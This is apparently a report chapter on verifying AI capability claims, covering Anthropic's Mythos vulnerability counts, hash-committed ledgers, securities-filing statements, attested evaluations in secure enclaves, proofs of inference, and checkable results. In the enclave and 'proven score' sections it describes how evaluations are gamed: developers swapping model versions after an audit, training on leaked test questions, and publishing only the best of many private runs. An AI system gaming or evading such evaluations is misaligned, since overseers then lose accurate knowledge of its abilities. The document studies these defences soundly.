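Six outside security firms do most of the reviewing. They reproduce each finding, decide whether it is a real vulnerability, rate its severity, and write the report for the maintainer. Anthropic chose and engaged these firms, and had also hired the contractors who did the 198 reviews at launch.

A firm that wants more work from Anthropic has a reason to be generous, but also a reason to be careful, since maintainers who receive bad reports will blame whoever wrote them. The May results suggest that the reviewers were willing to disagree with the model's ratings. Of the 1,752 findings they assessed that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, they rejected 165 as invalid, judged 493 to be real but less than high severity, and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Anthropic's own staff assessed a small number of these findings.

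Anthropic counts a finding as "valid" even if somebody else had already reported the flaw, or if the flaw is real but the maintainer probably won't fix it, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the affected code. Anthropic says it relies on the firms for the number of valid findings and learns the maintainer's view only later. It acknowledges that the firms sometimes wrongly accept or reject findings. It also describes the number of valid findings as just one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable.

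Including duplicates makes sense if the aim is to measure whether the model can find real flaws, because rediscovering a flaw that a human expert found last month takes the same skill as finding it first. But a duplicate doesn't make software safer, and it is evidence against any claim that only this model could have found the flaw. The number of new and useful discoveries Anthropic made is probably lower than 6,009.

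### Extrapolating from the reviewed findings

In May Anthropic used the reviewed findings to estimate the total number of serious vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of the 23,019 candidates high or critical, and reviewers had confirmed as serious 62.4% of the ones they checked. Applying that rate to all 6,202 gives nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said it was "on track" to have found.

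The calculation assumes that reviewers would confirm the 4,450 unreviewed findings at the same rate as the 1,752 reviewed ones. At half that rate, the total falls to about 2,500. The firms had established 1,094 of the findings, and the rest of the total was a forecast. Echo, a software supply chain company, objected that the reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random sample, according to Help Net Security. The high rate of valid findings may therefore apply only to the best candidates.

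Echo's objection is best supported for the less serious candidates. Reviewers had assessed 28% of the findings that the model rated high or critical, but only about 1% of the nearly 17,000 that it rated medium or low. The overall figure of 90.8% valid therefore provides almost no evidence about the medium and low candidates, which were the majority.

Later results give some support to Anthropic. By November the firms had reviewed more than three times as many findings, and the valid share had risen. That share should have fallen if the firms had started with a few good candidates and then moved on to poor ones. But the models kept producing new candidates, so there may always have been promising ones to send. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports over 29,000 candidates as of 8 October, of which people had reviewed about 6,000.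 In the following weeks the number of candidates grew by almost 9,000, while the number reviewed grew by only a few hundred.

Anthropic has also not explained part of the rise in the valid share. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), the dashboard on 26 August showed 5,008 reviewed findings and 4,576 valid ones, or 91.4%. By 2 November the reviewed total had grown by 1,368 and the valid total by 1,433. New reviews alone cannot make the valid total grow by more than the reviewed total. Either reviewers changed some earlier rejections to acceptances, or Anthropic removed some rejected findings from the reviewed total. Both could be legitimate corrections, but the published notes on the November update explain only changes to other totals.

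Reviewing a random sample would settle most of this with little work. If the firms reviewed 300 candidates drawn at random and found 90% of them valid, the true share would probably lie within three or four percentage points of that. The 6,009 findings the firms have confirmed are enough, without any extrapolation, to show that Claude models can find real flaws in large numbers.

### Severity ratings

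Claude's severity ratings have held up much less well than its judgements that a flaw exists. At launch, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of the 198 reports. By May, reviewers had lowered the rating to medium or below for about 31% of the valid findings that the model had rated high or critical, so the early sample was evidently not a good guide to the rest.

| Findings compared | High or critical according to Claude | High or critical on reassessment |
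|---|---|---|
| 1,752 serious-rated findings assessed by May | 100% | 62% |
| 27 findings with CVE records, analysed by Echo | 85% | 63% |
| Findings with a maintainer's rating, analysed by VulnCheck in September | 91.5% | 51.3% |

Echo compared the model's severity ratings for the 27 flaws with those of maintainers and independent scorers. The ratings differed for 14 flaws, and the model had rated 13 of those too high. Only one of the eight flaws it called critical kept that rating.

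One of the downgraded flaws was in Temporal, a program that companies use to run long sequences of tasks. Mythos Preview rated the flaw critical because an attacker could control other users' tasks. Temporal's maintainers rated it low because the attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. Severity depends on how people install and use a program, which is hard to infer from the source code alone.

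VulnCheck's result is the most striking of the three, but it may exaggerate how much Claude overrates flaws in general. Reviewers prioritized the findings with the highest ratings. Some findings get a high rating by mistake, so a group selected this way will tend to look less serious when someone else rates it, even if the original ratings were right on average. Maintainers may also lean towards low ratings, which mean less urgent work for them.

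The gap still matters for headline totals, because they are subject to the same selection. Anthropic counted 530 high- and critical-severity flaws that it had reported by May, using Claude's own ratings for those it had sent without review. If Claude also rated the flaws in the joint total of more than 10,000 serious flaws, a large share of them are probably less serious than the total implies.

Garrity also criticised Anthropic for leaving out the scores behind its ratings. The standard scoring system, CVSS, combines separate judgements, such as how an attacker reaches a flaw and what privileges the attacker needs. If Anthropic published those judgements, outsiders could see where Claude and the maintainers disagree. Anthropic's dashboard now lets readers filter findings by the rating from Claude, the firm or the maintainer, but its ledger shows only the final ratings.

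### VulnCheck's audit of the ledger

Along with the dashboard, Anthropic publishes a ledger that lists a hash commitment for each finding it has reported or plans to report. The project, the type of bug and any CVE number appear only when the disclosure period ends. In June, Garrity found 27 fixed flaws in the ledger, although Anthropic had announced 88 published advisories. Anthropic had added nothing to the ledger in the first three weeks after it was published.

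Anthropic made a large update to the ledger shortly before VulnCheck's September audit. The ledger then had 2,736 entries, about a tenth of the 26,153 candidates. Of these entries, 202 were listed as fixed, 245 as withdrawn and 2 as duplicates. Another 2,096 were with maintainers, and 191 had not yet been sent to them. In 18 cases, the maintainer had released a patch before Anthropic reported the flaw.

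The totals did not match. The dashboard listed 421 patched findings, more than twice as many as the ledger. Anthropic's separate list of CVE records had 70 entries, while the main ledger had 82. For GitHub advisories, the numbers were 49 and 77. Garrity suspected that AI had helped compile the ledger and that nobody had reviewed it properly.

He also argued that the withdrawals cast doubt on Anthropic's figure of 91.4% valid, since the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. This argument is weak. Anthropic says it may withdraw an entry because the finding was wrong, because somebody already knew of the flaw, or because an edit to the details created a new entry. Only the first is a false positive. The number of fixed flaws is also low because patches take time, so comparing it with withdrawals is little help in estimating how many findings are real.

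VulnCheck sells its own vulnerability data and ends these posts by inviting readers to try it, so it gains commercially from attention and perhaps from doubts about other sources. But Garrity took his numbers from Anthropic's public pages, where anyone could have checked them, and he also wrote that tools like Claude are very useful for finding vulnerabilities.

Anthropic has since corrected some of its records. In the November update, it lowered the totals for findings reported to maintainers, findings acknowledged and findings sent directly. Many reported findings had turned out to duplicate its other findings, and it had stopped counting some that it had withdrawn. It changed a date label from "Reported to tracker" to "Discovered or logged" and acknowledged that this date may be earlier than the old one. Anthropic now explains on the dashboard that the lists leave out CVE records and advisories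 for flaws still within the disclosure period.

The largest discrepancy remained on 2 November, when, as EconoTimes reported, the ledger marked 217 findings as fixed while the dashboard counted 629 as patched. The delay in revealing details might explain the gap, but Anthropic has not said so. These errors are a reason to treat the exact totals with caution. They have little bearing on the individual flaws with public patches, because the maintainers keep those records.

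### The curl case

The best-known dispute over a maintainer's verdict concerns curl, a data-transfer program that runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. After weeks of delay, someone else with access ran the model on curl's code and sent him the results. Stenberg (2026) described what happened next in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*.

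The report of 6 May listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities" in 178,000 lines of code. Curl's security team spent several hours on them and accepted one, which it rated low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentioned, and the last was an ordinary bug. The report also described other bugs that it did not call vulnerabilities. Stenberg counted about twenty bugs in all, with very few false alarms.

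If each of the five findings had a 90% chance of being valid, the chance that no more than one would be valid would be less than 1 in 2,000, so bad luck is a poor explanation for the difference between this result and Anthropic's own figures. However, curl is an unusually hard target, and its team may define a vulnerability more strictly than the reviewing firms do.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. He saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better. But he acknowledged that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find, and that he could speak only about one project. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* (2026) reported that many in the industry attributed the result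 to curl's strong security.

Curl's strong security cannot be the whole explanation, because the code still had vulnerabilities after the Mythos scan. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reports that a later release fixed 18 of them, four of medium severity and 14 of low severity, which a community effort had found after the scan. AISLE's AI platform found several, including one that had been in the code since 2001. The Mythos scan had missed that flaw, but it was a single scan with an unknown budget.

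OSS Scanner, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects, later provided a larger sample when it sent curl 45 reported vulnerabilities on 5 November. It rated one as medium severity and the rest as low. Stenberg (2026) reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that curl's maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. They judged 36 to be "just bugs" and three not to be bugs at all. The remaining report was completely wrong, and following its advice would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

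By curl's standard, only 11% of these 45 reports described vulnerabilities, but 41 of them (91%) described real problems in the code. That is close to the share of findings that Anthropic's reviewing firms call valid, so much of the disagreement may be about where a bug becomes a vulnerability. The firms are supposed to confirm vulnerabilities, but "valid" includes flaws outside a project's own threat model, and curl might well call those just bugs.

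Curl's standard has also become stricter because its maintainers, overwhelmed by reports, have decided to reject more of the minor ones. A report they reject now might have received a CVE record a year earlier. They still cannot dismiss every minor vulnerability, because a finder can appeal within the CVE system and get a record from someone else. A maintainer's acceptance is therefore weaker evidence for a trivial flaw than for a serious one.

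An Anthropic researcher also used OSS Scanner to find a serious vulnerability that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine, though Stenberg considered the necessary conditions extremely hard to meet. The curl project rated it high severity, and Stenberg called it one of the worst in a long time. He praised the report and its reproduction steps. But he did not know which model the scanner used, so the find cannot be credited to Mythos Preview.

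Together, the May scan and OSS Scanner account for seven of the vulnerabilities that Stenberg describes. In November, Stenberg said that curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities so far in 2026, and that every report in recent months had involved AI in some way. This doesn't mean Anthropic's models are worse than others, because the other researchers may also have used Claude.

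## Hash commitments, signed statements and attested tests

Most of the flaws Anthropic says its models have found are still secret, and for many of them the public has only a hash commitment. People sometimes use the word "attestation" for these commitments, for signed statements, and for cryptographic evidence that a computer ran a particular test. None of the three directly shows that a capability claim is true.

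### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters, called its hash. The same document always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Suppose a student notices on Monday that the key to a 20-question exam has a wrong answer. She wants to prove on Friday that she already knew, without telling anyone before Friday. On Monday she writes "The mistake is in question 7" and publishes the hash of that sentence. On Friday she reveals the sentence, and anyone can hash it and check that the result matches the hash she published.

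A commitment should be hiding, meaning that nobody can work out the document from the hash. The student's commitment is not hiding, because a classmate could hash the same sentence with each of the 20 question numbers and see which hash matches. If the student adds a secret random 20-digit number to the sentence before hashing it, the classmate has 2 × 10²¹ possibilities to try.

A commitment should also be binding, so that its author cannot swap in a different document later. To change her answer to question 12, the student would need a second sentence with the same hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find one with SHA-3, the hash function Anthropic uses. Even if she could choose both sentences freely before committing, finding a pair with the same 224-bit hash would take about 2¹¹² attempts, or more than 100 trillion years at a trillion attempts a second.

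But the student can cheat without breaking the hash function by publishing 20 hashes, one for each question, and opening only the one that turns out to be right. Readers therefore need to know how many commitments someone has made and what happened to the ones they didn't open.

### Anthropic's ledger

Each entry in Anthropic's ledger is the hash of a document about one finding. According to Anthropic, the document gives the project's name, the code version, the flaw's location, a description, technical details and steps to reproduce it. It also records when the flaw was discovered and how severe Claude and the reviewing firm thought it was, and it contains a separate hash of the file that triggers the flaw. The listed fields don't include a secret random number like the student's, but the commitment still hides its content well because an outsider would have to guess a long technical report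 word for word.

When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes a card for the finding with the sealed document attached. A reader can download the document, compute its hash and compare the result with the ledger. If the reviewing firm has changed its severity rating since the sealing, the card shows both ratings. Reviewers and maintainers have often lowered Claude's ratings, and a developer that could rewrite its records might hide the reductions.

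Anthropic never removes a hash from the ledger, but it can withdraw a finding. If it does so before revealing the finding, readers see only the hash, the date and the word "withdrawn". A finding withdrawn after it is revealed normally keeps its full card. Anthropic can also take back the reveal itself by withholding the report and the sealed document, so that new readers can no longer check the hash.

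It would be hard for Anthropic to fake discoveries by sealing a thousand guesses about where flaws might be and withdrawing the wrong ones. Each sealed report is supposed to include working steps for triggering the flaw, which nobody can write by guessing, and readers can count the withdrawals.

An opened entry proves that Anthropic had the document when it published the hash and has not changed it since. It does not prove that the flaw is real or that Claude found it. The maintainer, or someone who follows the steps, still has to confirm the flaw. The listed fields do not include the model's name, the prompt, the session record or the number of attempts, and a human researcher's report would fit the same form. If Anthropic added the session record to the sealed document, it could not later edit out any help that people had given, but readers would still have to trust that the record was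 accurate when Anthropic sealed it.

The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes. Anthropic takes the "date committed" in the ledger from its own records and warns that this date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. An entry dated March might have first appeared in public in September. That gap could matter when two parties claim the same discovery, as AISLE and Anthropic could have with the OpenSSL flaw. A reader who wants a reliable date needs a copy of the ledger that someone outside Anthropic saved at the time.

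### The fifteen hashes of 7 April

Anthropic's launch post contained fifteen hashes of reports and exploits, covering web browsers, operating systems, cryptography libraries, a phone's lock screen and a virtual machine monitor, the program that isolates a cloud service's customers from one another. Carlini and colleagues conceded in a footnote that the hashes prove nothing about the contents of the files, and that "they could be empty". None of the files was empty, because every empty file has the same well-known hash and none of the fifteen matches it, but they could have contained nonsense.

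An unopened hash is therefore almost no evidence that a flaw exists, since a company that had found no flaw could publish one just as easily. Its value comes from the promise to reveal the document behind it. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. For a flaw reported on launch day, the deadline was 20 August.

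All fifteen hashes were still unopened on 17 July, and it is unclear whether Anthropic opened them later. Anthropic had probably not missed a deadline by 17 July, because it would have had to report a flaw before 4 March, and the post describes work from the month before the launch. The post gives no reporting dates, so outsiders cannot calculate when each hash was due. If Anthropic reported a flaw at the start of June, for example, it had until the middle of October to open the hash.

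Nobody can look up an April hash in the November ledger, because the ledger's hashes are 512 bits long and come from documents in a different format. The ledger does reveal a flaw in Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language, that closely resembles one described in the April post. Only the original file could confirm that the two are the same.

The April hashes have one advantage over the ledger, since they appeared in a public post that anyone could copy that day. If Anthropic opens them, readers will be able to confirm that it had those particular findings by early April and did not take them from a later model or another team. If it leaves them closed long after the flaws are fixed, readers should lower their confidence in those findings, because a company with a genuine report would by then have little reason to withhold it.

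### Audit opinions

A signature adds evidence if the person who signs would suffer for signing something false. In accounting, attestation means that an independent accountant checks someone else's claim against stated criteria and signs a report. The most familiar example is the auditor's opinion that a company's accounts give a fair picture in all material respects. Auditors work partly from samples and offer reasonable assurance, not certainty. An auditor who signs carelessly risks being sued and losing the right to practise.

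Auditing works for financial accounts because detailed rules define terms such as revenue. No comparable rules define an autonomous discovery or a valid vulnerability, so an auditor would first have to agree on definitions with the developer. An accountant with no knowledge of security could then check some of Anthropic's figures. For example, they could compare the published number of confirmed findings with the reviewing firms' records, and report any rejected findings omitted from the total. This check would show whether Anthropic had counted correctly, but not whether the firms had judged the findings correctly.

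Developers can also sign statements about their own work. OpenAI has given formal attestations to outside assessors, and public companies must make many statements for which they are legally responsible.

### A capability claim in a share prospectus

Anthropic made a striking capability claim while preparing to sell shares. US companies must first file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus for investors, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it a week later. According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic stated in the amended version that Claude had written more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and that the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times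 the 2024 average.

The SEC does not vouch for such figures. The covers of the original filing and of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) both carry the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The auditor's opinion in a prospectus covers the financial statements, so it would not normally cover a figure about who writes the code.

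The threat of lawsuits gives the company a reason to be accurate. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement misstated a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important, or was misleading because of an omission. They generally do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and the company cannot avoid liability by showing that it was careful. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they investigated properly. Wilfully making a false statement in a filing can be a crime.

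Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company would publish a certain figure in a blog post with a probability of 90% if it were true and 40% if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 2.25, so publication raises a reader's belief in the figure from 20% to 36%. In a securities filing, the probabilities might be 80% and 10%, with the first lower because lawyers might cut some true figures that are hard to document. The ratio is then 8, and belief rises from 20% to 67%. Liability can make a published figure stronger evidence even though no outsider has checked it.

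The added evidence supports only what the company literally wrote. A code contribution could be a line of code or a whole set of changes, and the total might include tests and discarded experiments. Without a definition, an investor would struggle to prove the figure false. "Written by Claude" also doesn't specify who decided what to write or who checked it.

Anthropic's other figures vary widely with the verb used. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reported in September that Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development on its models. Anthropic used "leading" to mean that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. About 90% of the work involved "collaboration", in which Claude did large pieces under close direction. Anthropic could therefore truthfully give either figure for Claude's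 part in its work, and readers who saw only the 90% might think that people had almost stopped contributing.

The two figures in the filing are also hard to reconcile. If Claude's share were exactly 90% by volume, the remaining 10% would be 4.5 times as much code per engineer as in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to have written that much more by hand while Claude did most of the work. Claude's share would have to be about 98% for the remainder per engineer to be no larger than the 2024 volume. That is consistent with "more than 90%", but Anthropic may instead have measured contributions in some other way, such as by counting changes of any size. Neither figure measures how useful the code was.

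Anthropic was more cautious about the future. It wrote that it could imminently reach the level of AI-driven acceleration that its safety policy defines as dramatic, based on internal estimates and expectations about future models, not current ones. The statement will not be false merely because no acceleration follows. An investor would have to show, for example, that Anthropic had no such estimates or did not believe them. Congress excluded initial public offerings from the main legal protection for company forecasts, but courts still consider hedged wording and specific warnings.

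Liability can even encourage some kinds of exaggeration. Investors sue far more readily over risks a company failed to mention than over risks it overstated, so lawyers tend to add warnings. Such warnings make most businesses look worse, but an AI company's warning that its models may soon speed up their own development is also a claim about how good those models are.

News coverage removed some of the careful wording. With the title *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), LeMagIT turned a figure about the company's code into one about Claude's own code. Europa Press reported in its headline that the company saw a drastic acceleration as "imminent", and included the qualifications only in the article. Anthropic is liable for the wording in the filing but not for the stronger claims that most people read.

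### Tests inside secure hardware

Neither a hash nor a signature shows what happened when a model took a test. An evaluator who sends questions to a model over the internet cannot tell which version is answering. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a developer may have a reason to swap versions between the test and the release, because the version that sells best may not be the one that looks best in an audit. The evaluator also needs to keep the questions secret from the developer. Otherwise the questions may end up in the training data, and later scores will partly reflect memory.

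A secure enclave can help with both problems. It is a closed-off part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes how an enclave shows what software it is running. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from it. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software before running it, and the chip signs the list of hashes. The evaluator checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hashes match the expected software. The evaluator also supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include in the signed report, so that nobody can present an old report as a new one. The two sides send in the encrypted model and questions only after these checks.

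The hashes are useful only if the evaluator knows what software produces them. Ideally, the software is open source and always compiles to an identical file, so anyone can rebuild it and get the same hash.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype of such a test, built on Amazon's cloud service. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log. People who later use the model in another enclave receive evidence that its hash matches the one in the log. Users could therefore notice if a developer tested one version and sold another.

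Schnabl and colleagues used the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is tiny by frontier standards. Amazon's enclaves had little memory and could not use GPUs, the chips that normally run AI models, so the team compressed the model to 4 bits per parameter. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

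| Where the model ran | Precision | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, in an enclave | 4-bit | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, no enclave | 4-bit | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU, no enclave | 16-bit | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this ratio matches the run without an enclave. By the listed prices, the enclave run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run. Most of the difference came from using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU, and the enclave roughly doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expected that enclaves on suitable GPUs could cut the overhead to about five times. At the prototype's speed, a model would need about ten months to write the 50 million tokens that AISI allowed for a single security task.

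Enclaves on GPUs are much faster. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports tests of two open models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on a single Nvidia H100. Both ran well enough for practical use, although the enclave made users wait longer and reduced how much work the chip could do. The paper warns against assuming one fixed overhead for every model. Trask and colleagues put the overhead at less than 5%, citing a 2023 post by Nvidia.

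Frontier models are too large for a single GPU. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, while a model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, so the model alone would fill more than twelve H100s. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, the available GPU enclaves could not yet handle work spread over several chips.

### The Gemini pilot

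Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, ran what they believe was the first test of this kind to combine one organisation's secret commercial model with another's secret questions. A 2024 pilot with AISI and Anthropic had used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of data. The new test ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from an earlier Gemini generation, on one H100 in Google's cloud. The questions, on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, came from a reserve set for AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these questions. The nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) encrypted them, decrypted the answers and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set of private questions on the same model.

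The pilot showed that two organisations were willing to put real secrets into an enclave, but its guarantee was weaker than the design is meant to provide. Google's code for running the model included proprietary parts that AVERI could not inspect. The team decided that replacing them would take too much engineering, and AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system and get an identical file.

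People usually trust an enclave because the cloud company and the chip maker would have to conspire to defeat it. But Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI therefore had to trust the company it was testing more than it would have if someone else had provided the cloud and the verification.

Researchers have also attacked some enclaves by observing side effects of a computation or by manipulating memory. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that readers can rely on whichever one they trust. However, breaking any one of those enclaves would be enough to leak the model or the questions.

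### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can replace trust in the chip with a mathematical check. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's parameters, runs the model on a question, and computes a proof that those parameters produce that answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the parameters. A set of such proofs, with a fixed rule for marking the answers, would establish a score.

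Computing the proof takes far longer than running the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a system called zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and that checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. At that rate, proving 500 runs would take about 54 hours, and a model with a trillion parameters is more than a hundred times larger.

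Researchers are trying to reduce the work. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a method that proves each layer of a model separately, so many computers can share the job, and uses hashes to link each layer's output to the next layer's input. The proof for each layer is only about 7 kilobytes, but that figure applies to layers up to 768 values wide, the width of the smallest GPT-2.

*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a faster check. The developer commits to every intermediate value in the computation but reveals only the values along one path through the network, with the parameters involved. The commitment takes about 6 milliseconds and the check about 12. But the proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes, and the developer has to disclose some parameters. Because the verifier sees only part of the computation, the check is also more likely to miss a small amount of cheating than a proof of the whole run.

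### A proven score on a poor test

*Attestable Audits* shows that a proven score can reveal little about a model's ability. The enclave could truthfully attest to a score of 51.4% on MMLU. The score rose to 57.4% when the team excluded answers that its software could not read. The uncompressed model scored 58.9% on a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues cite a published score of 66.7% with five worked examples in the prompt. An enclave could have attested to any of these scores, and a reader who saw only the lowest would have underestimated the model.

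A proven score can also be too high if the model trained on the test questions. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had trained on leaked test questions. An enclave can keep new questions secret, but it cannot show whether the developer trained the model on old ones. Bucknall and colleagues note that people admired GPT-4 for drawing a unicorn in a programming language for diagrams. The drawing seems less impressive given that a public forum had collected many animal drawings in that language, and the model may have trained on them.

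Developers can also choose which results to publish. According to a study that Trask and colleagues cite, one frontier company tested 27 private versions of a model on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena and then published the best score. Attestation would have confirmed that score without revealing the other 26. A public log of every attested run would make such selection visible, but only if the developer could not practise on the same test elsewhere first.

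Some of the judging may also happen outside the hardware. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI's staff read the decrypted answers and decided which were harmful, so the enclave's attestation could cover the answers but not those decisions.

For a claim like Anthropic's, an attested run could supply some of what the ledger lacks. It could show that a model with a known hash, given a short prompt and a copy of some software, produced a particular bug report without further human input. The enclave would have to contain the software and all the model's tools, and enclaves would first have to support much larger models than they do today. Readers would also need a record of the failed runs. Mathematics is an easier case because a computer can check a finished proof directly, regardless of who wrote it or how many attempts it took.

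## Results that anyone can check

Readers can check some results without using the model or trusting the company behind it. Examples include mathematical proofs, solutions to code puzzles, and weather forecasts once the weather has arrived. A developer can choose friendly partners who will praise a weak model, but a sound proof checker will reject a false theorem no matter who runs it. Suppose a check passes 90% of right answers and one in 10,000 wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is then 9,000, so a pass raises the probability that an answer is right from 20% to over 99.9%.

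That confidence applies only to the answer. To conclude that a model produced it, readers must also rule out that people did. This is fairly easy when specialists had failed to solve the problem for decades, because a company's staff are unlikely to have solved it themselves and then credited their software. A correct answer to a hard enough problem is therefore strong evidence for an existence claim, as is a public patch for a software flaw.

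### What a proof checker verifies

In December 2026 OpenAI published six papers by an unnamed internal model that disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Two spaces have the same topology if a continuous map with a continuous inverse matches their points one to one. They are smoothly equivalent if some such map is also smooth in both directions, with no corners or points where the slope becomes infinite. According to the conjecture, every smooth space with the topology of the four-sphere, the surface of a ball in five-dimensional space, is smoothly equivalent to it. The model disproved the conjecture by finding an exception, which mathematicians call an exotic sphere.

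OpenAI also released a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof contains the definitions, the theorem and every step as code. A program called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed logical rules from the definitions, earlier results and a few axioms. A placeholder can stand in for a missing step, but Lean can list every placeholder and extra axiom that the theorem depends on.

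The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones, and recommends the tool Comparator for both. Someone first states the theorem in a file that readers can trust. Comparator then checks that the submitted proof has exactly the same theorem, with the same definitions behind it, and uses only permitted axioms. In its strictest mode, it also runs several independently written proof-checking kernels, so a false proof would have to exploit bugs in all of them.

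GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that a separate public build accepted OpenAI's proof with only the standard axioms and no missing steps. Go Check Yourself, a small auditing site, read the files without running them. Its *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) reports no placeholders or added axioms in 327,902 lines of code, apart from the file that sets the challenge. It also found that OpenAI's settings for Comparator switched off one of the independent kernels. Because the proof is public, anyone can switch that kernel back on.

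Readers can trust the result without reading all 327,902 lines. They need to check that the theorem's statement, which is only a few lines long, and the definitions it relies on match what mathematicians mean by the conjecture. OpenAI adapted the statement from Mathlib, a large shared library of formal mathematics.

This check matters because Lean cannot verify that a statement is the one its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone mistakenly defined "prime" as any odd number, Lean would accept a trivial proof, since every even number is 1 plus an odd number.

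The Lean proof also covers much less than the six papers. It establishes that an exotic sphere exists, but not that there are infinitely many, as the papers also assert. It takes a different route from the lead paper, whose argument uses a tool called Khovanov homology, so the conjecture is false even if that argument fails. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, pointed out that the lead paper's argument had no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison, who helped develop the approach, was joking, but had also started a project to write the missing proof.

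### The origin of the curve seeds

ECDSA, a widely used method for signing digital messages, relies on equations called elliptic curves. In 2000, the US government adopted a set of standard curves that the National Security Agency (NSA) had generated from numbers called seeds. The NSA did not explain where the seeds came from. A hash of each seed fixed part of the curve's equation, so the agency could not choose that part directly, but some people suspected that it had tried many seeds until one gave a curve with a secret weakness. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best-known explanation for the seeds, in which an NSA employee hashed a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise.

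*What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) describes how an internal version of Claude found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Claude noticed that in some seeds the first bit of every 32-bit block was zero. This would happen by chance once in 5,810 times, but it fits a generator that was common in the 1990s. Claude then worked backwards to the generator's starting values, which for the most widely used family of curves were clock times from May 1997 to April 1998.

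Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) reports that he wrote his own version of the algorithm to verify the claim. For example, the seed of the curve P-256 is the 1,842nd candidate the generator produces when it starts at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

The match cannot be a coincidence. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so if each second gives 10,000 candidates, the method can produce about 6 × 10¹¹ of the 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds. The chance that an unrelated seed would be among those candidates is less than 1 in 10³⁶. Even if Claude had tried a billion other methods first, the match would still be conclusive.

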